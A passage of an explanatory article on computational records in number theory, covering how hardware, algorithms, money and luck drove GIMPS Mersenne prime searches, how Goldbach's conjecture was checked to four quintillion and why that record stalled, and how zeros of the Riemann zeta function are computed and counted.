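|---|---|---|
| Weighted transform (1994) | more than 2× | 1.26× or more |
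| Proofs instead of double checks (2020) | nearly 2× | up to 1.26× |
| Better P−1 factoring | perhaps 1–2% | under 1.01× |
| GPU and its program, against a 2018 PC | 14× | 2.4× |
| Integer transforms and tuning, cheap GPU | 5.6× | 1.8× |
| Mixed transforms, data-center GPU | 1.06–1.15× | 1.02–1.05× |

GIMPS credits the weighted transform with making the project possible on home computers. George Woltman built the transform into the program he started the project with, so it contributed nothing to the growth since 1996.

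The P−1 figure is an illustration. GIMPS made the second stage of the method much faster on computers with plenty of memory, but a P−1 run avoids a full test only when it finds a factor, so a version that finds factors for one or two more of every hundred exponents avoids one or two percent of the full tests.

The comparison between a GPU and a PC comes from the checks on the previous record prime, M(82589933). PrimePages' *282589933* (2018) gives 12 days for the Core i5 that found it, a little over 6 days for a faster desktop processor, 72 hours for 16 cores of a rented Amazon server and 21 hours for an Nvidia V100 GPU. The chip and the people who wrote FFT programs for it both contributed to this gain, and nobody has separated their contributions. The same is true of every new generation of Intel and AMD processors, for which Woltman rewrote the core of Prime95 to use the new instructions.

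Since May 1997, when the frontier was at 1 million, the total work has grown by a factor of about 2.9 million, or between 21 and 22 doublings. The proofs account for at most one of those doublings. Almost all the rest came from faster chips, more chips, and code tuned to them.

Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mersenne Primes, GPUs, and a Number With 41 Million Digits* also credits the latest prime to hardware, in this case GPUs, rather than to a new equation or algorithm. That is fair for the final step, but Durant's GPUs ran a test with an error check from 2018 and proofs from 2020. Without those, another volunteer would have had to repeat each of his tests.

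### When chips changed direction

The floating-point FFT needs 64-bit numbers, because shorter ones would leave too little room for rounding errors. Graphics and AI mostly need 32 bits or fewer, and Nvidia has designed its chips to match that demand. Its recent consumer chips do one 64-bit floating-point operation for every 64 at 32 bits, according to *Integer NTT on RTX 20xx, A100 vs RTX 30xx, 40xx, 50xx*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Older consumer chips had a better ratio. GIMPS had come to recommend consumer GPUs only for trial factoring. The data-center chips in Durant's search, the A100 and H100, kept their 64-bit units.

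The whole-number transform that Peter Montgomery had proposed on the project's mailing list in 1996 got around this problem. Woltman adapted an integer transform that Yves Gallot had written for another prime search. The program calculates remainders modulo two primes, 2^31 − 1 and 2^61 − 1, instead of rounded numbers. Both are Mersenne primes, so these remainders are as easy to take as remainders modulo M(p).

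Together the two remainders determine any whole number up to about 92 bits long. This is enough for words of 32 or 33 bits, because the square of such a word has about 65 bits and adding up 4 million products brings the total to about 87. The floating-point version could fit only 17 or 18 bits in a word, so it needed 7.5 million words for the record prime, compared with about 4 million for the integer version.

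The next table gives microseconds per squaring for M(136279841) or a number of similar size. Most of the timings come from *PRPLL NTT now supports both CUDA and OpenCL*, another forum thread. The first two for the RTX 4060, a cheap consumer card, come from *FP64 Performance*. The last column gives the best time with any method, and on the A100 and H100 the best method is a mixture of the other two.

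| GPU | 64-bit floating point | Integer | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 5,959 | 1,421 | 1,071 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (server) | 850 | 156 | 125 |
| A100 | 381 | 464 | 332 |
| H100 | 193 | 250 | 182 |

An idea that had been available for almost thirty years made the RTX PRO 6000 more than five times as fast, though it would have slowed down an H100. The idea became valuable when chip designers cut back on capacity for the arithmetic that the older method used. Part of the gain therefore restores speed lost to that change.

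In 2013, testing M(57885161) took 39 days on a Core 2 Duo. An RTX 4060 would need about 39 hours for the same number with the old floating-point program, and about 7 hours with the best program of October 2026. Of the total speed-up of roughly 130, the card accounts for a factor of 24 and the programming for a factor of 5.6. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the progress on a cheap machine came from ideas, compared with almost none on an H100.

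Memory bandwidth has since become the limit on the RTX 4060. At 1,421 microseconds per squaring, the program moved 264 gigabytes a second, close to the card's maximum of 272. Faster arithmetic would not have helped, so later gains had to come from moving less data. For similar reasons, the older RTX 2070 was slightly faster than the RTX 4060 on an early version of the integer program.

Woltman and his colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimize the version released on 9 October 2026. On the RTX PRO 6000, it does a squaring in 125 microseconds, down from 156 with the version of 22 August. This 25% increase in speed over seven weeks equals about five months of hardware growth at the 16-month doubling time that The Prime Pages inferred, and it moves the frontier by 8%.

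This does not fully explain why volunteers finished 32 times as many first tests a day in November 2026 as in March, since the largest speed-up in the table, on the RTX PRO 6000, is 6.8-fold. Credit rose only 3.6-fold over the same months, which suggests that some owners of consumer cards switched from trial factoring to tests once their cards could run them quickly. Either new machines joined as well, or the two daily counts are unrepresentative.

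### Two million dollars

Luke Durant spent around $2 million on his search, according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*, which took the figure from The Washington Post. At its peak, he was testing about 12 times as many numbers as all the other participants combined, according to Scientific American's *Record-Breaking Prime Number, 41 Million Digits Long, Blows Mathematicians’ Mind*.

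The frontier rose from 114 million in October 2023, the month he joined, to 137 million in June 2025. By the cube law, that advance took 74% as much work as everything before it. It was more gradual than it looks in the log, where the last seven one-million milestones are all dated 18 June 2025. Volunteers had finished nearly all of those exponents earlier, but a few unfinished ones had delayed the milestones.

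About 450,000 exponents between 114 million and 137 million needed a full test. If Durant's GPUs had run all of these tests, each would have cost between four and five dollars.

An H100 needs 6.9 hours to test a number the size of the record prime. At that rate, a buyer would have needed 66 of these chips to match the whole project's first tests in March 2026, and about 2,100 to match those of November. The project's 21.3 PFLOP/s in November is a credited figure, so it is of little use to compare it with the measured 23.8 PFLOP/s of a machine with H200 chips that ranked 89th on the June 2026 list of the fastest supercomputers by TOP500 (2026).

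The largest AI data centers have more than 100,000 such chips. Suppose someone rented 100,000 H100s for a year and ran nothing but first tests, starting at N₀ = 143 million. The time for one test grows as p² log p, and about 36% of prime exponents survive trial factoring. Adding up the tests as in the cube law gives

chip-seconds = 0.36 × k × (N³ − N₀³) ÷ 3

where k is about 7.1 × 10^−14 seconds, from the H100's time on the record prime. A year on 100,000 chips is 3.16 × 10^12 chip-seconds, which puts N at about 700 million. Numbers of that size would no longer fit in the chip's fast memory, so the tests would run slower than the formula assumes. At half the speed, the frontier would still reach about 570 million.

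The exponent would thus grow four- or fivefold in a year. It last grew that much between 2009 and 2024. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the year's computing would cost $1.75 billion, nearly 900 times what Durant spent. The search would probably also find the first prime with 100 million digits, which needs an exponent above 332 million and would earn $150,000.

### Luck

Chips, ideas and money make more tests possible, but chance determines how many primes those tests find. Samuel Wagstaff, Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance developed a heuristic argument that gives the expected number.

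A random number near 2^p is prime with a probability of about 1/(p ln 2), where ln is the natural logarithm. M(p) has a better chance because it can't have any factor smaller than 2p. Ruling out all the primes below 2p raises the probability by a factor of about e^γ × ln(2p), where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. So

chance that M(p) is prime ≈ e^γ × ln(2p) ÷ (p ln 2).

Only about one in ln p of the numbers near p is prime, and only prime exponents can give Mersenne primes. This factor of ln p nearly cancels the logarithm in the chance that 2^p − 1 is prime. Adding up the chances for exponents from x to 2x gives e^γ × (ln 2x − ln x) ÷ ln 2 = e^γ, or about 1.78. This doesn't depend on x, so each doubling of the exponent should bring the same number of new Mersenne primes, but take eight times as much total work as the doubling before.

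Between December 2018 and October 2024, the volunteers pushed the frontier from about 82 million to 123 million without finding a prime. Under the heuristic, that range should contain one prime on average, with a 36% chance of none. The long wait for the 52nd Mersenne prime was therefore ordinary bad luck, prolonged by the slower search. If total work had kept doubling every 24 months, the frontier would have reached the prime in spring 2023, about a year and a half before Durant found it.

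The run before it was much stranger. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *51st known Mersenne prime found* reported in 2018 that GIMPS had found a dozen Mersenne primes in fifteen years, triple the expected number. The heuristic predicts 4.7 primes between the exponents of the 2001 and 2018 records, and the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 300. Those odds somewhat overstate how unusual the streak was, since people single out a streak only after seeing it. Since it began, GIMPS has found 18 primes where the heuristic predicts about 12, and the chance of 18 or more is about 7%.

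So the record's apparent steadiness between 2003 and 2018 was due in good part to luck. With average luck, the table at the start of this section would list about five primes for those years instead of ten, and a plot of them would look much less regular.

Durant was also slightly lucky. Exponents between 114 and 137 million should yield 0.47 Mersenne primes on average, so a search of exactly that range had a 38% chance of finding at least one. At that rate, finding a Mersenne prime of that size costs about $4 million on average. The imagined year in the data center would yield about four primes.

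GIMPS has found no further prime since October 2024. On 4 September 2026 it confirmed M(82589933) as the 51st Mersenne prime in order of size, after volunteers had verified every smaller exponent. By 4 December they had tested all exponents below 143,161,703 at least once. The range between the record prime's exponent and that limit should contain only 0.13 primes on average, so it is not surprising that none has been found there. With the computing power available in March, volunteers would have needed about 25 years to cover the range that should contain one more prime according to the heuristic. A full year at the November rate would raise the limit to roughly 220 million and should yield about one new prime.

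There could still be an undiscovered Mersenne prime smaller than the record. Volunteers have double-checked all exponents only up to 84,267,107, and some of the first tests between there and the record were Lucas–Lehmer runs without the Gerbicz check. That range is expected to contain 1.2 Mersenne primes, each with a 1–2% chance of having been missed because of a faulty run, so the chance of an overlooked prime is at most about 1 in 40.

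## How was Goldbach's conjecture checked to four quintillion, and why has the record stood since 2012?

GIMPS volunteers are still extending their search for Mersenne primes, but the Goldbach record dates from 4 April 2012. Tomás Oliveira e Silva of the University of Aveiro in Portugal and his collaborators finished checking the conjecture up to 4·10^18, or four quintillion, that day. Processors have become much faster since then, so the record should have kept rising if hardware set its pace.

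### The smallest prime that works

For every even number n, the record program found the smallest prime p such that n − p is also prime. For n = 30, it rejects 3 and 5 because 27 and 25 are composite, and stops at 7 because 23 is prime. The result varies erratically from one even number to the next: it is 19 for 98, 3 for 100 and 5 for 102.

To find the primes up to N, the program's sieve only has to cross out the multiples of primes up to √N. At the record's limit √N is 2 billion, and there are about 98 million primes below it. No computer could hold a list of all the numbers up to 4·10^18, so a segmented sieve works through the range in short blocks. The blocks should fit in the processor's cache, a small memory on the chip that is much faster than main memory.

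Large primes make this difficult, since a prime near 2 billion has no multiple in most blocks. A program that went through all 98 million primes for every block would waste nearly all its time. Fast segmented sieves therefore file each large prime under the block that contains its next multiple. By the formula on the project's page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the record program needed about 600 megabytes of memory at 4·10^18, or roughly 6 bytes per prime.

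The program then handles many even numbers at once. It stores a block of numbers as a row of bits, with a 1 for each prime. Shifting the row by 3 marks every even number that is 3 plus a prime, and a processor can combine 64 bits in one operation. Among the eight even numbers from 90 to 104, the shift by 3 marks 92, 100 and 104. The shift by 5 adds 94 and 102, and the shift by 7 adds 90 and 96. Only 98 is left, and the first shift to mark it is the shift by 19.

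The work of sieving and the work of trying primes both grow only a little faster than the range. The sieve crosses out each number about 3.1 times on average in a range up to 4·10^14 and 3.3 times in a range up to 4·10^18. The average number of primes p to try rises in proportion to log n. In samples, Llorente-Saguer measured an average of 14.1 near 10^11 and 15.4 near 10^12, so the average would be about 24 at the record's limit. A range 10,000 times as long therefore takes about 12,700 times as much work.

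Every even number from 4 to 4·10^18 can be written as the sum of two primes, the smaller of which, p, never has to exceed 9,781. On 16 January 2012, Silvio Pardi, of Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics, found the case that requires this p, which is 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. Subtracting any of the roughly 1,200 smaller primes from that number leaves a composite number. Up to 4·10^14, the largest p required is 5,569, so making the range 10,000 times as long raised the maximum by about 76%.

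An even number n is a counterexample only if n − p is composite for every prime p up to n/2, not just for the first few thousand primes. In 1922, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured a formula for the expected number of Goldbach partitions. It predicts at least 1.5 quadrillion partitions for an even number near 4·10^18, and the program has to find only one of them.

### Better code and more machines

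In 1993 Matti Sinisalo raised the limit to 4·10^11. Five years later, Deshouillers, te Riele and Saouter, in *New Experimental Results Concerning the Goldbach Conjecture*, raised it to 10^14 with a method that avoided sieving the whole range. For each stretch of up to a billion numbers, their program found a few hundred large primes q at or near the start. It then added each q to every prime in a fixed table, and stopped when the sums covered all the even numbers in the stretch. A stretch of a billion numbers near 10^14 contains about 31 million primes, but the program never needed more than 413 values of q.

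The number of large primes needed hardly depends on how high the stretch lies. Near 10^200 and 10^300, Deshouillers and his co-authors needed between 222 and 231 of them for a billion numbers, about as many as near 10^14. But proving just one of them prime at that height could take an hour. Another drawback, at any height, is that the method usually misses the smallest p.

In *Verifying the Goldbach conjecture up to 4·10^14* (2001), Richstein returned to a segmented sieve and spread the work over various workstations. Oliveira e Silva began his project in 2001.

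| Limit | Date | Largest p needed | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·10^11 | 1993 | 3,163 | – |
| 10^14 | 1998 | – | 0.5 years |
| 4·10^14 | July 2000 | 5,569 | – |
| 10^18 | April 2007 | 9,341 | – |
| 2·10^18 | November 2010 | 9,341 | – |
| 4·10^18 | April 2012 | 9,781 | 782 years |

The 782 years include some double-checking, and a single pass took about 683. Between 1998 and 2012, the limit rose 40,000-fold while the processor time rose about 1,400-fold, so each hour of processor time covered about 29 times as many numbers. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the advance came from using more processor time, and the rest came from faster chips and better code.

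It is hard to tell how much of the speedup since 1998 came from better code, because nobody seems to have run the old and new programs on the same machine. In 1998, one processor of a Silicon Graphics server took about 73 hours on average to check 10^12 numbers. The record program took 48 minutes near 10^18 on one core of an Intel i3 desktop chip, which is about 91 times faster. The i3 ran at 3.3 GHz and the older chip at about 200 MHz, which accounts for a factor of 16 or 17. The remaining factor of about 5.5 comes from larger caches, chips that do more per clock tick, hand-written assembly code and the different method.

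Recent programs for graphics cards give a cleaner comparison. *GoldbachGPU* (Llorente-Saguer, March 2026) describes a first version that did the sieving on the computer's main processor. An H100 took 19 seconds to reach 10^10, and a consumer card, the RTX 3090, took 21. Both spent most of that time waiting for the sieve. Moving the sieve onto the card made the program 13 times faster on the same hardware.

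Even so, the new sieve slows down badly at greater heights because it goes through its whole list of primes for every block. If its running time keeps growing as Llorente-Saguer measured, an RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card of 2025, would need about a day to check 10^12 numbers near 10^18. That is some 30 times as long as one core of the old i3 took with the record program, so at that height a good sieve makes more difference than fourteen years of new hardware. Llorente-Saguer has since replaced this sieve but has not yet published timings for the replacement.

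The last stage of the record depended on more machines. In September 2011 Pardi began running the program on a grid of research computing centers, in jobs of about six hours each. *Grid Computing for Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2012) reports that the grid did 19% of all the tasks in seven months. The project ran six times as fast as its average over the previous six years and finished at least two or three years ahead of the trend.

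That average overstates the grid's effect, because the project had already sped up. Judging by the dates in its log, the project completed about 3,600 stretches of 10^12 numbers a day in the summer of 2011 and about 6,900 a day from mid-September until the end, so the grid roughly doubled the pace.

### A ladder of primes

The check's most important use was in the proof of the odd Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that this holds for all sufficiently large odd numbers. In 1989 Chen and Wang showed that it holds for all odd numbers above 10^43000, which left far too many cases for any computer to check.

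The limit is much lower under the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), which extends RH to the functions that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. If GRH holds, checking the even conjecture up to 1.615·10^12 is enough to settle the odd one. Deshouillers and his co-authors passed that point in 1998, so from then on the odd conjecture followed from GRH. But GRH had no proof until November 2026.

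Helfgott's 2013 proof needed only a finite part of the GRH, which David Platt had confirmed by computer, as *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015) explains. In May 2013 the theoretical argument covered all odd numbers above 10^29, and Helfgott later lowered this limit to 10^27. Helfgott and Platt (2013) covered all smaller odd numbers in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, using a "ladder" of primes that Saouter had introduced in the 1990s.

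As a small example of the ladder, suppose someone has checked the even conjecture up to 100. The primes 97, 193, 257 and 353 can serve as rungs, each at most 96 above the last. Subtracting 257, the rung below 301, from 301 leaves 44, which is 3 + 41, so 301 = 3 + 41 + 257. The four rungs extend the odd conjecture to 453 without anyone having to check each odd number.

With the even conjecture confirmed up to 4·10^18, the rungs can be 4·10^18 apart. They still have to be proven primes, and proving a general 31-digit number prime is slow. Helfgott and Platt therefore used Proth numbers, N = k·2^n + 1, with k < 2^n. Such a number is prime if some a satisfies

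a^((N−1)/2) = −1 mod N.

For example, 97 = 3·2^5 + 1, and 5^48 ≡ −1 (mod 97), so 97 is prime. For a 31-digit number, this calculation takes about a hundred squarings.

With n = 52, there are 888 candidates within 4·10^18 of each prime in the ladder, and about one in 36 of them should be prime. The program started from the farthest candidate and worked back until it found a prime. In 130,917 places it found no suitable Proth prime and used an ordinary prime instead.

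Helfgott and Platt divided the computation into 492,700 ranges, each 2^54·10^9 wide. Dividing the total length by the longest permitted step gives the smallest possible number of rungs:

492,700 × 2^54 × 10^9 ÷ (4·10^18) ≈ 2.2·10^12.

The ladder thus has at least 2.2 trillion rungs. Building it and checking it with separate software took about 40,000 core-hours (4.6 core-years), or about 65 microseconds per rung. At the i3's speed, checking every even number up to the top of the ladder would take about 800 trillion core-years.

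The new ladder reached more than 80 billion times as high as Saouter's, which ended at 10^20. Helfgott and Platt attribute a factor of 10 million to the wider steps that the 2012 record allowed, and a factor of about 10 to more processor time. Faster computers and better sieving account for most or all of the remaining factor of 800.

The proof could probably have used a lower record. With steps of 4·10^14, Richstein's limit, a ladder to 10^27 would need 2.5 trillion rungs, about as many as the existing ladder has. Proth primes are too sparse for steps that short, so each rung would have needed a slower primality test, but the whole computation would still have taken far less than 782 core-years.

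While sieving, Oliveira e Silva's program also recorded every gap between consecutive primes, including one of 1,476 after the prime 1,425,172,824,437,699,411. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the counts of gaps and of smallest primes p agreed very well with predictions from another conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood.

### Why the record stopped

The project's page gives no reason for stopping except that 4·10^18 was "our desired verification limit". Neither cost nor technology forced the team to stop. Doubling the limit would take about 380 years on one i3 core, or two weeks on 10,000 of them. At an assumed price of two cents per core-hour, that would cost about $67,000, a thirtieth of what Luke Durant spent on his Mersenne search. Numbers up to 1.8·10^19 fit in a 64-bit machine word, so a program could raise the limit more than fourfold before it needed slower arithmetic.

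If the record had grown in step with hardware that doubled in power every 16 months, the rate The Prime Pages inferred for prime searches, it would now stand at about 7·10^21, almost 2,000 times the actual limit.

The record has most likely stood because a higher limit had lost most of its value. Helfgott's proof removed the main theoretical use for one a year after the record. Helfgott and Platt could have extended their own ladder to about 2·10^31 with more processor time, but they stopped because the proof already covered those numbers, and they called any such computation "nugatory".

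A higher limit would also add little evidence for the even conjecture. The expected number of partitions is already in the quadrillions and still rising, so a further search will almost certainly find no exception. That makes it less rewarding than a Mersenne search, which eventually turns up a new prime.

After 2012, faster chips and better programs both reduced the computing time needed to extend the record, but nobody with enough computers wanted to do it. So hardware didn't set the record's pace in those years, but this isn't evidence that better ideas would have extended it.

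### The claims of 2025

In 2025, several people claimed to have passed 4·10^18. The most ambitious claim is in the abstract of the preprint *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), which extends the range to six quintillion. That adds 10^18 even numbers, but the preprint lists partitions for only 32 numbers and acknowledges that an exhaustive sieve was not possible with the computers available.

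*Goldbach Conjecture Verification Beyond 4e18* (2025), a dataset with its own program, does cover every even number in a range, but the range ends at 4·10^18 + 2,000,000. Checking its million numbers took about two hours, whereas one core of the i3, at its usual speed, would have taken 6 milliseconds. The dataset's description contrasts the new method with one that needs millions of tests per number, but trying the smallest primes first takes only about two dozen tests per number.

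A third effort used volunteers' web browsers and announced a world record after checking another 7·10^13 numbers. This raised the limit by less than 0.002%, and the old program could have checked those numbers in 56 hours on one i3 core. The organizer acknowledged that an open network could not rule out false reports. GIMPS solved this problem with its short proofs, but no comparable proof is in use for a Goldbach check, so anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the computation.

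Even an honest check can be wrong without anyone noticing, because a faulty program gives the same output as a correct one, that no counterexample was found. In Llorente-Saguer's second program, several threads could change the same machine word at once, so some of the crossings-out were lost. In tests, the sieve left 2.7% of composite numbers marked as prime, so the program could accept a partition that included a composite number. A reader of the published code noticed the error. Llorente-Saguer then repeated the check to 10^13 with a corrected program, which took 3.4 times as long as the faulty one to reach 10^12 on the same machine.

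The accepted record still depends partly on trusting its program, because the team repeated only 581,701 of the 4 million stretches, about one in seven, before it stopped double-checking in May 2013. The team also recorded the number of primes in each stretch, which can expose many sieving errors when compared with a count from another method. None of the 2025 claims combines a complete check of a substantial new range with safeguards like these.

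### Where the two-prime conjecture stands

The even conjecture was still open in early December 2026. In 1973, Chen Jingrun published the classic partial result, a proof that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors.

In September 2026 an AI system proved a different weakening of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The Liouville function λ equals −1 for such numbers and +1 for all others. Every prime has λ = −1, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this statement, which someone had posed as a question on MathOverflow in 2018. The weaker statement also allows numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. This gives many more possible pairs, because about half of all numbers have λ = −1, whereas only about one number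 in 43 near 4·10^18 is prime.

Alexander Mangerel proved the statement in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming GRH. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then removed both restrictions in two days. It reportedly proved the statement for every multiple of 4 on the first day and found a new, elementary argument for every even number greater than 2 on the second.

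The main step of that argument concerns a prime p greater than 3. It shows that 2p is always the sum of two numbers u and v with λ = +1. For p = 5, for instance, 10 = 4 + 6. The full result follows quickly. Write the even number as 2m:

- If λ(m) = −1, then m + m is already a suitable sum.
- If λ(m) = +1 and m has a prime factor p greater than 3, write m = pc. Then λ(c) = −1, and multiplying 2p = u + v by c gives 2m = cu + cv. Both terms now have λ = −1. For 20, c is 2, and 10 = 4 + 6 becomes 20 = 8 + 12.
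- The remaining values of m have no prime factors except 2 and 3. They follow from 8 = 3 + 5, 12 = 5 + 7 and 18 = 5 + 13, by multiplying both sides by a number with λ = +1.

GPT-6 Astra proved the main step by contradiction. If some 2p had no such sum, a version of λ on the remainders mod p would have to be multiplicative everywhere, so every perfect square mod p would have the value +1. But some prime is itself a square mod p, and it has the value −1 because it is prime.

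The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An independent reviewer recompiled it and confirmed that the final theorem matched the claim and that no steps were missing. The reviewer's numerical test covered only 249 even numbers, since the proof did not depend on checking a range. The proof does not settle Goldbach's conjecture, because it can't ensure that either of the two numbers is prime.

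Such a review must include comparing the Lean theorem with the claim. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this on 4 December with a deliberately misleading version of the even Goldbach conjecture. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. Karazoupis used such a difference in place of an exact equation, which made the pair 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. The proof passed all six checking programs that Karazoupis tried. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, the number 6.

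## How are the zeros of the zeta function computed and counted?

A computer can only approximate values of the zeta function, which have endless decimals, whereas a Goldbach check uses whole numbers and gives exact results. Even so, Platt and Trudgian proved that some 12 trillion zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2 and that there are no other nontrivial zeros up to the height they reached.

The proof compares the number of zeros found on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, with the total number of nontrivial zeros up to the same height. If the two numbers are equal, every nontrivial zero up to that height is on the line.

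### Counting the zeros on the line

At a point 1/2 + it on the line, the value of the zeta function is a complex number, with a size and a direction. A smooth function θ(t) gives the angle through which to turn that number to make it real:

Z(t) = e^(iθ(t)) × ζ(1/2 + it).

This is called Hardy's function, although Riemann used it first, according to *A computational history of prime numbers and Riemann zeros* (Moree, Petrykiewicz and Sedunova, 2018). Turning a number doesn't change its size, so Z is zero exactly where the zeta function is. If Z is negative at one height and positive at another, it must pass through zero between them, and that zero lies exactly on the line. For example, Z(98) is about −2.47 and Z(100) is about 2.69, so there is a zero between heights 98 and 100. It is at 98.83, but a program can count it without locating it that precisely.

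A good way to search for zeros is to evaluate Z at the Gram points, where θ(t) is a multiple of π. On average, these points are spaced like the zeros, and Z usually has opposite signs at neighboring Gram points, though exceptions are common. In *On the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function in the Critical Strip*, van de Lune, te Riele and Winter (1986) covered the first 1.5 billion intervals between Gram points and found exactly one zero in 72.6% of them, none in 13.8%, two in 13.4%, and three or four in the rest.

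When an interval seems to contain no zeros, the program evaluates Z at more points nearby. Zeros can be hard to find this way because two may lie very close together. Van de Lune and his co-authors found a pair about 3,000 times closer than average, between which Z reaches only about −0.0000002. If Z touched zero without crossing it, evaluating more points would never reveal a change of sign.

### Counting all the zeros

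Write N(T) for the number of nontrivial zeros with heights between 0 and T, on or off the line. It is close to a simple formula:

N(T) ≈ (T/2π) × ln(T/2πe) + 7/8.

For T = 100, T/2π is 15.915 and log(T/2πe) is 1.7673. Their product is 28.127, and adding 7/8 gives 29.002. By 1925 John Hutchinson had found 29 zeros on the line below height 100, so the counts seem to agree.

But the formula is only an approximation, and rounding its result can give the wrong count. Just above the first zero, at height 14.14, it gives 0.45, although the true count is 1. The error is usually written S(T). *Improved estimates for the argument and zero-counting function of the Riemann zeta-function* (2024) reports a largest error of 2.57 up to height 10^11, and mathematicians have proved that S(T) takes arbitrarily large values.

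Before 1950, people checked the count of zeros by following the zeta function along a horizontal path at height T, starting in the region where its sum converges and ending on the critical line. If the real part of the function is never zero on the path, the error in the estimated count is at most 1/2, and rounding gives the correct number. This check took a separate calculation, and it was hard to find a height where it worked.

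Alan Turing wanted the computer to do the whole check unaided, and he found a way to use the values of Z that it had already computed. Although S(T) jumps up and down, its average is close to zero. Booker's *Turing and the Primes* illustrates the idea with a graph of the zeros up to height 100. Between heights 90 and 100, the true count averages only 0.01 below the formula's value. If the search had missed two zeros lower down, the count would average 2.01 below it, and the mistake would be obvious.

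To turn this into a proof, Turing derived an explicit limit on how far the errors can add up. Trudgian later improved it. In the version that Platt (2017), in *Isolating some non-trivial zeros of Zeta*, used, the integral of S(t) over any stretch that ends at height t, and starts above 528, is at most

2.067 + 0.059 × ln t.

At height 3·10^12 this bound is 3.76. Missing zeros always come in pairs, because a search for sign changes overlooks an even number of zeros on the line, and any zero off the line has a mirror image on the other side. If the count at T were too low, it would be at least 2 too low throughout the next stretch. Over a stretch of length h, the integral of the true error would then exceed the measured one by at least 2h. If the measured errors average to zero there, 2h can't be more than 3.76, so a stretch of length 2, where 2h would be 4, rules out any missing zeros.

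A stretch of that length contains eight or nine zeros, and checking these extra zeros lets a program certify the other 12 trillion. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false within the range, Platt's program would have searched forever for sign changes that did not exist.

### Three ways to compute Z

Counting the zeros takes almost no time compared with evaluating Z at trillions of points. Jørgen Gram, Ralf Backlund and Hutchinson evaluated Z by Euler–Maclaurin summation, adding the first terms of 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and estimating the rest with an integral and a series of corrections. At height t this takes at least t/(2π) terms, or 16 at height 100.

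Riemann had a much faster method, but he never published it. Carl Ludwig Siegel worked it out from Riemann's notes in the Göttingen library and published it in 1932. The Riemann–Siegel formula is

Z(t) ≈ 2 × the sum of cos(θ(t) − t ln n) ÷ √n, for whole numbers n up to √(t/2π),

plus a small correction. At t = 100, θ is 87.97 and the sum has only three terms: 1.000, 0.694 and −0.574. Twice their sum is 2.24. The first correction adds 0.45, which gives 2.69, correct to two decimals.

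At height 3·10^12 the Riemann–Siegel formula has about 691,000 terms, compared with 480 billion for Euler–Maclaurin. Edward Titchmarsh used it in the 1930s to extend Hutchinson's count of 138 zeros to 1,041. *New computations of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line* (Bober and Hiary, 2016) points out that there are 1,042 zeros below the height he gave, so his count seems to have been one short.

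The third method, by Odlyzko and Schönhage, evaluates the same sum together at many heights on an evenly spaced grid. From one grid point to the next, each term of the sum turns through a fixed angle, meaning it is multiplied by a fixed complex number b. Each term's values along the grid therefore form a geometric progression.

Taking the Fourier transform of the whole grid turns each of these progressions into a geometric series, which adds up to a single fraction of the form a/(z − b). The program must then add up all the fractions at many values of z. Odlyzko compared this to finding the gravitational pull of many stars at many places, where a distant cluster can be treated as one object. Grouping the fractions in a similar way makes the work for the whole grid little more than the work for a single value by Riemann–Siegel. An inverse FFT then gives the sum at every grid point, and interpolation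 gives its values at the heights between them.

The method doesn't speed up the computation of a single value, and it needs a lot of storage. Near zero number 10^20, where the Riemann–Siegel sum has about 1.5 billion terms, Odlyzko's program computed 65 million zeros in about 250 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Odlyzko estimated that the older method would have taken 75 million hours.

The next table shows how many terms and how much time each method would need for all the zeros up to height 3·10^12. The middle columns count terms, with one evaluation per zero. The times are for one 2 GHz Pentium 4, a home-computer chip from the early 2000s, and are scaled from the speeds of two projects from that period, described below. The Euler–Maclaurin time is calculated as if each term took as long as a term in the Riemann–Siegel formula.

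| Method | Terms for one value at the top | Terms in total | Growth of total cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler–Maclaurin | 4.8·10^11 | 3·10^24 | T² | over 100 billion years |
| Riemann–Siegel | 691,000 | 5.7·10^18 | T^(3/2) | 225,000 years |
| Odlyzko–Schönhage | – | – | nearly T | 2 years |

The last step saves a factor of about 100,000. It could not have saved much more than a factor of 460,000, the average number of terms in the Riemann–Siegel sums. Comparing N^(3/2) with N gives a factor of 3.5 million, which is therefore too high for this range.

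### The records

Most entries in the following table come from the list by Moree and colleagues. The heights from 1956 to 1979 are calculated from the number of zeros.

| Published | Who | Zeros | Height | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Gram | 10 | 50 | Euler–Maclaurin |
| 1914 | Backlund | 79 | 200 | Euler–Maclaurin |
| 1925 | Hutchinson | 138 | 300 | Euler–Maclaurin |
| 1936 | Titchmarsh | 1,041 | 1,468 | Riemann–Siegel |
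| 1953 | Turing | 1,104 | 1,540 | Riemann–Siegel |
| 1956 | Lehmer | 25,000 | 22,000 | Riemann–Siegel |
| 1966 | Lehman | 250,000 | 171,000 | Riemann–Siegel |
| 1968 | Rosser, Yohe, Schoenfeld | 3,500,000 | 1.9 million | Riemann–Siegel |
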